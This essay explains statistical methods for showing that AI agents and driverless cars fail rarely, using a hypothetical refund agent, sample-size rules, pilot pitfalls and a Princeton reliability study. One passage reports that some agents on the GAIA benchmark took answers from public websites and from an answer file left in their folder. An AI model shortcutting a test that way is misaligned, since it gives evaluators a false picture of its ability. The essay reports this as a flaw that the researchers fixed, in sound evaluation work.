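A further objection to early release is that it changes who dies. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a city's roads, 800 of them in vehicles and 200 on foot. Driverless cars might reduce deaths in vehicles to 650 but increase deaths on foot to 250. Total deaths would fall by 10 percent, but pedestrian deaths would rise by a quarter, and pedestrians didn't choose to use the new cars. Supporters of early release can reply that delay also affects who dies, since another 150 people would die in vehicles. Whether 100 fewer deaths overall justifies 50 more among pedestrians is a moral question that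 can't be settled with the model. The Department for Transport takes a position in its draft principles, which state that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

The objection about drunk drivers also depends on who switches. Cars that are 10 percent safer than average may bring no benefit, or even cause more crashes, if sober drivers buy them first, but they could prevent a great many crashes if used by people who would otherwise drive drunk. Regulators can set the threshold for release but have much less influence over who uses the cars.

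### How much safer people want machines to be

Several surveys have asked the public what level of safety it would accept. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that they were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China, and that the researchers randomly assigned half to questions about human-driven cars and half to questions about self-driving cars. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-level scale from "never accept" to "fully accept".

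The researchers plotted the share of people who accepted each risk against how often the harm occurred, then compared the two groups at the same level of acceptance. For example, they took the death rate that half of one group accepted for human-driven cars and found the rate that half of the other group accepted for self-driving cars. From these comparisons, rather than by asking people directly, they found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe on average, which means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths.

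In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths, compared with 4.7 in the Chinese data. The ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China) and property damage (3.5 in both). In a separate test, young Koreans were given a description of a self-driving taxi as five times as safe as human drivers. They rated its risk about as acceptable as that of an ordinary taxi, but the idea of riding in it still frightened them more.

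The ratios are more informative than the absolute risks that people said they would accept. Half of the Koreans accepted a death rate from human-driven cars of about 1 per 100,000 people a year, but the actual rate was 8.5, so people were rejecting a risk they already take every day on the roads. Their answers are a poor basis for an absolute limit, but the ratios are less affected because both groups probably understated what they would tolerate in practice.

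In the first study of *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car, or a human ride-share driver, would have to be before they would accept a ride. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer. Respondents also rated their own driving by estimating what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer cars.

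That scale didn't let anyone say they drove worse than average, so the researchers asked another 896 people to rank themselves among all American drivers. The median person claimed to be safer than 76 percent of them. In a third study, 1,925 online workers wanted, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68 percent. The researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate their own driving. These participants lowered their self-ratings by about 12 points and required less safety from human drivers, but the level they required from self-driving cars did not fall detectably.

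Overconfidence therefore explains only part of the higher demand. Participants may have had good reasons for caution that the questions left out, such as doubt about a claimed safety figure. When Liu and colleagues described both kinds of car as equally safe to Chinese and Korean students, lower trust accounted for much of the gap in risk acceptance. All these surveys asked about imaginary rides, and Shariff and colleagues warn that actual behaviour could differ substantially.

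More recent British evidence suggests that people care about how a standard is explained. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three locations and reported moderate support for the careful and competent standard. Participants accepted it more readily once they understood that it was stricter than average driving, though many found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. The department also cites a survey by the firm DG Cities, which found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase support for automated vehicles, though safety was not a priority for many respondents.

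Such evidence can help an organisation predict whether people will use a system, and it gives those who bear the risk some say in the limit. It doesn't show that the limit people ask for would do the least harm. The reasoning in *The Enemy of Good* implies that waiting for cars to become four or five times as safe could lead to many more deaths. Some operators may be able to meet that limit without delay, since Waymo's published record suggests that its driverless taxis already crash far less often than average drivers.

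### A limit for the refund agent

Surveys about fatal crashes are a poor guide to how many refund errors customers will tolerate, so the shop has to choose its own limits. It might require the agent to make no more errors than the clerks overall (2 percent), no more serious errors (5 per 100,000 requests), and no more wrongful refusals in any large group of customers. The agent easily meets the overall limit but makes twice as many serious errors as the shop would allow. The $120,100 it saves each month doesn't make up for exceeding that limit, but the shop could spend the money on safeguards that reduce serious errors.

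## How many cases it takes to show that serious errors are rare

The example assumes the refund agent makes ten serious errors per 100,000 requests, but a real shop would have to estimate that rate by checking cases. The overall error rate is easy to estimate. If an auditor reads 1,000 random decisions and finds ten errors, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the overall rate is below 1.7 percent, which is within its limit of 2 percent. But the same sample reveals very little about serious errors. An agent ten times worse than this one, averaging one serious error per 1,000 requests, would still have a 37 percent chance of making none in 1,000 requests.

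### The rule of three

Suppose each case has the same chance *p* of a serious error and the cases are independent. The chance that *n* cases contain no serious error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how many error-free cases would rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* cases without an error, the same rule gives an upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate.

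| Rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed (exact) | Rule of three | Cost of reading them at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 | $600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 3,000,000 | $6 million |

Showing that the system meets the shop's own limit of 5 serious errors per 100,000 requests, or 1 in 20,000, would take 60,000 error-free cases, which would cost $120,000 to check. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

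The 95 percent confidence level means that an agent with an error rate at or above the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing the test without an error. It is not the probability that this agent's error rate is below the limit, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

### Tests in which some errors occur

If errors are rare and independent, the number of errors in a large test follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *m*, the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer is

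e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + … + *m*ᵏ/*k*!)

The upper confidence bound is *m* divided by the number of cases, where *m* is set so that this chance is 5 percent. With no errors, *m* is 3.0, which gives the rule of three. With one error it is 4.7, and with ten it is 17.0. So if the refund agent makes ten serious errors in 100,000 requests in a month, we can conclude only that its rate is below 17 per 100,000.

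A test that allows no errors fails many agents that are good enough. The refund agent's true rate is 1 serious error in 10,000 cases, so it makes three on average in 30,000 cases and has a 5 percent chance of making none. An agent with half that rate has only a 22 percent chance of passing. To have an 80 percent chance, an agent can average at most 0.22 errors in 30,000 cases, or about 1 in 134,000, which is 13 times lower than the limit being tested.

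The shop can make the test fairer to good agents by allowing a few errors and checking more cases:

| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | How many times better than the limit an agent must be to pass 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 91,500 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 105,100 | 2.7 |
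| 10 | 169,600 | 2.1 |

An agent exactly at the limit still has a 5 percent chance of passing, whichever row the shop uses, as long as the shop chooses the row before the test begins.

### How far driverless cars would have to drive

Driverless cars pose the same problem on a much larger scale. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of doing so without a death.

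Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than ruling out a high one. To estimate the rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence, a tester has to observe about 96 deaths. That number is (1.96/0.2)², where 1.96 is how many standard deviations a 95 percent confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate. At the death rate for human driving, observing that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

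Proving an improvement over people can take even longer. If people's death rate is λ₀ and the cars' true rate is λ₁, the number of miles needed is

*n* = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements take many more miles to prove. Showing that cars are 20 percent safer would take 11 billion miles, and showing that they are 5 percent safer would take 215 billion. If the tester accepts a 50 percent chance of missing a 20 percent improvement, 5 billion miles are enough.

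Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for less severe harms, which are much more frequent:

| What the test has to show | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20 percent improvement over people, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

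An operator with a large fleet can therefore compare its injury and crash rates with those of human drivers long before it can compare death rates. The same formula applies to refunds. If the agent made 4 serious errors per 100,000 requests and the clerks made 5, the shop would need about 2.5 million requests, more than two years' worth, to show that the agent was better.

These figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. American drivers' death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) adds that companies have an incentive to pick a human baseline that makes their cars look better, and that every software update may mean the miles driven before it no longer count as evidence.

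### Software that must almost never fail

Researchers had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software more than twenty years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing a single copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

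Developers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but this can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The last bugs take so long to find because they rarely cause a failure.

They identified an exception for systems that make few decisions in use but that testers can run very quickly, which need much less testing time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.14 million years for a system that makes ten decisions a second, but 1.3 years for one that makes one decision a day. The refund agent partly fits, because a computer can replay years of requests in a short time. But someone also has to judge whether each answer was right, and for refunds this takes much longer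 than running the agent.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated the chance that a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* hours without one. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the program's failure rate, that chance is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again, and an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first see a billion such hours. By the same reasoning, if the refund agent handles 30,000 requests without a serious error, the chance that it handles the next 30,000 without one is only about half.

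Other kinds of evidence help less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92 percent, which leaves a lot of doubt about a system that must almost never fail. Having several teams write separate versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote improves reliability, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the gain is much smaller than if they failed independently.

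People have often cited this work as showing that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their paper, Littlewood and Strigini denied setting any such limit. The lowest rate a tester can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget. The refund shop can afford to test for a rate of 1 in 10,000. To show a rate of one in a billion, it would need 3 billion error-free requests, which would take 2,500 years to arrive.

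### Using confidence gained before the test

The shop can test fewer cases if it already has good reason to think the agent is safe. Bayesian methods express this belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates, and update it with the test results. But when a test produces few or no errors, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which assessors can seldom justify.

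Conservative Bayesian inference does not need a complete prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues start from a single belief, such as 90 percent confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than human drivers'. Of all the priors consistent with that belief, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

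If the test produces no errors, this worst-case prior contains only two possible rates. One is the developers' goal *g*, which has the probability θ that the assessor gave it. The other is a rate just above the limit *p*, which has the remaining probability. After *n* error-free cases, the odds that the system meets the limit are θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ to (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, these odds have to reach 19 to 1, which gives

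*n* ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − *g*)

Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as people, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. An assessor who was only 10 percent confident would need 476 million. For a refund agent with a limit of 1 serious error in 10,000 requests and a goal of 1 in a million, the same two assessors would need about 7,500 and 52,000 requests. With 50 percent confidence, the result is almost the same as the rule of three.

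This saving is only as reliable as the initial belief. According to the formula, an assessor who starts out 95 percent confident that the agent meets the goal needs no test at all. Errors also sharply increase the number of cases needed. If the refund agent makes one serious error in the test, and the shop assumes that no agent could have a serious-error rate below one in a billion, the shop needs about 123,000 cases instead of 7,500, compared with 47,400 under the Poisson bound. The increase is so large because an error is strong evidence against the belief that the agent is almost perfect.

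Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. The shop could write a rule in ordinary code that blocks any refund larger than the price of the order. Ideally, the confidence figure would be based on the share of systems that met their goal after passing similar checks in the past, but few organisations keep such records.

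### Simulation and hard cases

Simulation lets testers run far more cases than they could collect in ordinary use. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but warned that the simulator and whatever judges the answers then become the main sources of doubt. Suppose the shop replays 30,000 requests and has software check the results. If the checker misses half of all serious errors, finding none shows only that the agent's serious error rate is below 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. The shop can measure how much the checker misses by planting known errors among the cases, although real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

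Testers can also concentrate on the cases most likely to go wrong, then weight the results by how common those cases are in ordinary use. Suppose 2 percent of refund requests concern orders worth more than $5,000, and serious errors can occur only in these. A limit of 1 serious error in 10,000 requests overall then equals 1 in 200 large orders. The shop needs only 600 large orders without a serious error, and checking them costs $1,200 instead of $60,000.

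The shop needs fewer cases only because it assumes that the other 98 percent of requests are safe. Without this assumption, it would also need 29,400 error-free cases from those requests, which brings the total back to 30,000. The rule that blocks refunds above the order price makes the assumption more plausible, but the agent might still alter another customer's large order while handling a small request.

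Sampling hard cases is also difficult when nobody knows in advance which ones are hard. A shop that tests large orders because it expects trouble there may overlook a fault in how the agent converts currencies. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road driving with simulation and accelerated testing, but thought some uncertainty would remain until the cars were in use.

### Near misses

Near misses are more frequent than serious errors, so a tester can estimate their rate from fewer cases. The refund agent might select the wrong customer's order but correct itself before paying. If one in twenty wrong selections leads to a serious error, a limit of 1 serious error in 10,000 requests corresponds to 1 wrong selection in 500. The shop could show that the agent meets this limit with 1,500 cases containing no wrong selections.

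The calculation fails if the ratio is wrong. If one slip in five ends in a serious error, the same result allows four times as many serious errors as the shop thinks. The shop can estimate the ratio only by observing some of the serious errors it is trying to avoid. An update may also change the ratio by removing harmless slips and leaving the dangerous ones.

Companies that test driverless cars in California have to report how often a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, analysed 528 of these takeovers from 51 months of Waymo's tests. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next takeover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They considered such forecasts useful for planning tests but warned against treating the takeover rate as a measure of safety. Companies could reduce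 takeovers without making the cars safer, and drivers who come to trust a car may become slower to step in. Extrapolating from past tests also can't show whether the latest software change has made things worse until the next failure occurs.

### Extrapolating from the tail

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so testers can learn more by repeating a request than by running it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use this variation to forecast failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. For each request, they estimate the probability *q* that the model produces a specified harmful output. A request that seems safe after one run might have a *q* of 1 in 1,000.

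The researchers then look at how *q* varies among the riskiest requests. They convert each *q* to a score, −ln(−ln *q*), which rises with *q*. If the distribution has a Gumbel tail, a common shape, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. From 1,000 requests, they can forecast how risky the riskiest of 100,000 will be.

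To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested two versions each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. In 72 percent of cases, forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), because some forecasts were much further off. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

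This accuracy is enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to prove that an agent meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as those in use. Each forecast uses only ten scores, so one unusual request can change it considerably. For the refund agent, the method could reveal requests on which the agent occasionally pays far too much. It would miss a fault that occurs every time the agent processes an invoice in a new format if the test contained no such invoices.

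### Choosing the sample size

The shop can plan its test as follows, using its own limit of 1 serious error in 20,000 requests.

1. Fix the definition of a serious error, the limit and the confidence level, here 95 percent.
2. Estimate the agent's true rate and decide how likely a good agent should be to pass. Suppose the shop has added safeguards, expects a rate of 1 in 80,000, and wants at least an 80 percent chance of passing.
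3. Choose how many errors to allow. The shop expects the agent to be four times better than the limit. That isn't quite enough for a test that allows two errors, which requires 4.1 times, but it is enough for one that allows three.
4. Calculate the number of cases. For three errors, the upper bound on the expected number is 7.75, and 7.75 × 20,000 is 155,000.
5. Work out the time and cost. The requests take about a month and a half to arrive, and reading them all costs $310,000. If serious errors can occur only in the 2 percent of requests that concern large orders, the shop can read 3,100 of them for $6,200.
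6. If the test is still too expensive, narrow what the agent may do or keep people approving its decisions. Raising the limit to suit the budget would defeat the purpose of setting it.
7. Write the plan down, draw the cases at random from the requests the agent will handle, and leave the agent unchanged until the test ends.

The last step guards against stopping when the results look good. Suppose the shop is testing for a rate below 1 in 10,000 and restarts the count after every serious error until it has 30,000 error-free cases in a row. An agent with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 will eventually pass, after about 190,000 requests on average, which takes the shop less than two months. A less obvious mistake is to check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they meet any row of the table of allowed errors. If the shop does this from 30,000 cases with no errors up to 105,100 cases with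 five, the same agent passes about 13 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A shop that wants to check early can use a sequential test, which sets a stricter standard at each check to keep the overall chance at 5 percent.

Counting similar cases as independent can be an even more serious mistake. Suppose the shop builds its 30,000 cases by writing 300 requests and rewording each one 100 times. If the agent treats all versions of a request alike, the shop has tested only 300 independent cases, and an error-free result shows only that the error rate is below 1 percent. If the results for different versions are only partly correlated, a common approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (*c* − 1)ρ, where *c* is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 cases count as about 600 independent cases.

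Cases from ordinary use can be correlated too. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao describe how failures cluster when successive inputs trigger the same fault, or when one failure corrupts the system's internal state and makes the next more likely. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless. But in an earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they warn that in the worst case even a very slight correlation can make a claim dangerously optimistic.

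The shared fault described earlier, which adds a hundred serious errors in one month out of twenty, shows how this can happen. The agent's long-run rate is 1 in 10,000, so it should pass a test that requires 30,000 cases without a serious error 5 percent of the time. If all the cases come from a single month, it passes about 21 percent of the time, because the fault is absent in most months. Drawing the same number of cases from many different months would make the test more likely to include the fault.

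## Why a good pilot may not predict production

A pilot can include enough cases and still mislead, because the sample-size calculations assume that the tested cases resemble those the system will meet in use. Pilots tend to be easier than ordinary work, because the people who run them want to limit harm and keep the system's surroundings steady.

Suppose the refund shop runs a three-month pilot on 6,000 requests, with clerks checking each decision. Several features of this pilot could make the agent look more reliable than it is, and each leaves different signs after launch.

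### Cases and customers

The shop would sensibly start with simple requests. Suppose 80 percent of the requests it normally receives are routine, and the agent gets 0.5 percent of those wrong but 3 percent of the unusual ones. Its overall error rate is then the usual 1 percent. If 95 percent of the pilot's requests are routine, the pilot's error rate is only about 0.6 percent. After launch, the overall rate immediately rises to 1 percent, while the rate for routine requests stays at 0.5 percent.

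To avoid this, the shop can draw the pilot's cases at random from all requests. If some are too risky, the agent can record what it would have decided while a clerk makes the real decision. The shop should also measure the error rate for each type of request, so that it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. If a sale of fragile goods raises the share of unusual requests from 20 to 40 percent, the overall rate rises to 1.5 percent even though the agent is unchanged. The shop can't make this calculation for a type of request that didn't exist during the pilot, such as claims under a product recall.

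Customers who volunteer for a pilot are also easier to deal with, because they tend to describe the problem clearly, attach the right photograph and tell the truth. After launch, wrongful approvals may rise gradually as dishonest customers learn what the agent accepts, and wrongful refusals may fall mostly on people who write unclearly. The shop can choose pilot customers at random instead of asking for volunteers, have staff pose as fraudsters, and reword real requests to see whether the decision changes.

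### Staff who repair errors

In a pilot, a clerk who sees the agent pick the wrong order may correct it without reporting it. If clerks fix six of every ten errors this way, an agent with an error rate of 1 percent appears to have a rate of 0.4 percent. Once the clerks return to other work, two and a half times as many errors reach customers, although the agent makes decisions as before.

Such repairs easily go unrecorded when the people who judge an agent also work alongside it. That arrangement is probably common, since *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), citing a survey by Pan and colleagues, reports that 74 percent of agents in production depend mainly on human evaluation. The shop should save each decision before anyone can edit it and have auditors mark the saved version. It should also log any earlier help from staff, such as phoning a customer for a missing order number,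 because nobody will give the agent that help later.

### Software updates and connected systems

A pilot measures one version of the software, with one set of instructions. Rabanser and colleagues warn that each model update can change an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't capture, and that even a small change to its instructions can alter its behaviour. Suppose the refund agent handles 40,000 requests without a serious error, the supplier updates the model, and the agent handles 20,000 more without one. The shop needs 60,000 such requests to show that the agent meets its limit of 1 serious error in 20,000, and the total reaches that number. But the version now in use handled only the last 20,000, which are enough to rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,700.

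*AlphaEval* (2026), which presents a benchmark built from companies' real tasks, includes a survey of 27 AI product companies. Of the companies surveyed, 63 percent had low confidence in whether model updates improved their products, and 70 percent relied on developers to test as a side task. The survey is small, but it suggests that an operator shouldn't count on its supplier to notice a problem.

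A bad update usually shows as a sudden rise in errors from the day it arrives, including on requests that the agent used to handle correctly. The shop can prepare by keeping the same version throughout the pilot, saving a few thousand requests, and running both versions on them when an update comes. Auditors then need to read only the requests on which the two versions' decisions differ, because where the decisions match, both are right or both are wrong, and the difference between the error rates is unaffected. The same version may also decide differently from one run to the next, so the shop should first run the old version twice to see how many differences arise by chance.

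The systems around the agent change too. During a short pilot, the order database and payment service may never fail or change their formats. In production, errors can cluster in the hours of an outage or begin on the day someone renames a database field, and they will affect many unrelated kinds of request. To test the agent under these conditions, the shop can delay responses, rename fields and return incomplete order records in a copy of its systems. Incomplete records deserve the most attention because they are harder for the agent to detect than a missing response, and it may base a decision on half an order.

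### Rare cases

The pilot's 6,000 requests include 0.6 serious errors on average, so there is a 55 percent chance that they include none. The pilot's length also matters. The shared fault described earlier appears in one month out of twenty, so there is an 86 percent chance that it will not appear in the three-month pilot. After launch, such problems appear as failures that nobody has seen before, often around an event such as the January returns season.

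Making the pilot somewhat larger helps little. The shop can instead write rare cases, such as a product recall or a wholesale order in a foreign currency, and check what the agent does with them. It should report these results separately, because it can't use invented cases to estimate how often such requests arrive.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton recreated several of these differences in their test of 15 models. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used τ-bench (tau-bench), the airline customer service benchmark mentioned earlier, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or pays refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

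The researchers ran each task five times. They also had a language model reword the tasks the way hurried people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate tests, they changed the names and formats of the data and introduced faults, such as timeouts or incomplete responses, into a fifth of the tool calls.

They scored each dimension from 0 to 1:

- Consistency combines the formula given earlier, (2*p* − 1)², with measures of whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time.
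- Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80 to 68 percent when someone rewords the tasks scores 0.85 for that change.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90 percent confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.
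- Safety is 1 minus the share of tasks with a rule violation times the average severity of those violations, which count as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

Overall reliability is the average of the first three. An agent that does the worst possible thing in 1 percent of tasks still scores 0.99 on safety.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, averages scores over both benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. One agent with 28 percent accuracy has a higher reliability score (0.76) than another with 53 percent (0.73). Reliability rose slightly over time, mainly on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

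Newer models broke fewer rules and were also clearly better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But a calibrated agent may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. A separate measure of this ability is the chance that an agent gives a success higher confidence than a failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scored 0.54. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence carried almost no information about whether they were right, so the refund shop couldn't rely on asking its agent which cases to hand over.

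The agents handled technical faults well, but the test was fairly gentle. The testing software retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of success, so only about 2 percent of all calls failed permanently. Rewording the requests caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can search for the wrong thing. A pilot in which staff write all the requests in the same tidy style would not reveal this weakness.

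The scores have other limits besides the small number of airline tasks. Each benchmark was run with only one set of supporting software. GPT-4o, the language model that judged safety, rated severity from 0 to 10. Its instructions described scores of 6 to 8 as "high" severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula counts them as medium. Using five runs per task also slightly inflates the consistency scores. An agent that fails at random one time in ten should score 0.64 for consistency of outcomes, but with five runs it scores 0.71 on average.

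The study itself also shows how a test can go wrong. An early version of the consistency formula gave a task zero unless all five results were identical, which made agents look less consistent than they were. On GAIA, some agents found the answers on public websites, and the folder they worked in held a file with the correct answer. The researchers fixed these problems before the final version. A shop that tests its agent on old requests faces a similar risk if the order record already shows what the clerk decided.

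The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, all from 2026. They were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. As of late November 2026, the newest model on the dashboard was released in May, so the results don't cover the strongest current models.

### Whether better models will make reliability redundant

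Even a capable agent's reliability needs to be measured separately from its accuracy, because agents with equal accuracy can fail in different patterns, as with the two 90 percent agents compared earlier. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right would also be reliable, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. At 75 percent accuracy, an agent's consistency score can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. At 99 percent, it can't be lower than 0.96, so the score no longer separates good agents from bad ones. But the refund agent is already 99 percent accurate, and the shop most needs to know how serious its 1,000 monthly errors are.

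In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that reliability would stop being an issue for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy. For the refund agent, that means between 100 errors a month and one. They doubted that agents based on language models were on course to reach that range. They acknowledged that extending the trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years, but they expected each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before. That expectation is a judgement, and they describe their findings as tentative.

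### Succeeding every time and succeeding once

If an agent has a chance *p* of succeeding at a task and its attempts are independent, it succeeds on all of *k* attempts with probability *p*ᵏ, and on at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Researchers call the averages of these over all tasks pass^*k* and pass@*k*. They can be very far apart, and average accuracy alone doesn't determine either of them. Here are three agents that all have an accuracy of 90 percent:

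| Chance of success on each task | Succeeds on all five attempts | Succeeds at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent on every task | 59 percent | 99.999 percent |
| 99 percent on half the tasks, 81 percent on the other half | 65 percent | 99.99 percent |
| 100 percent on nine tasks in ten, 0 percent on the tenth | 90 percent | 90 percent |

The more an agent's success rate varies from task to task, the closer its rate of succeeding on every attempt comes to its average accuracy. Estimating five successes in a row as 0.9⁵, from an average accuracy of 90 percent, will therefore usually give too low a figure. The gap between the two rates can still be large in practice. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under simulated production conditions, cites τ-bench results in which agents that succeeded 60 percent of the time on one attempt succeeded consistently on only 25 percent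 of tasks.

Measuring how often an agent succeeds on at least one of several attempts is useful when someone or something can tell which answer is right, as when a programmer runs five versions of a function and keeps the one that works. The refund agent pays on its first attempt, so extra attempts don't help the customer. If many customers send nearly the same request, the shop should measure how often the agent succeeds on every attempt, because each failure means one customer gets a different answer from the rest. The shop can't measure this in a pilot where the agent decides each request only once. It would have to run a few hundred requests several times each, without paying any refunds.

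### Task length and the demand for reliability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a curve showing how each agent's chance of success changes with that time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way.

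Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

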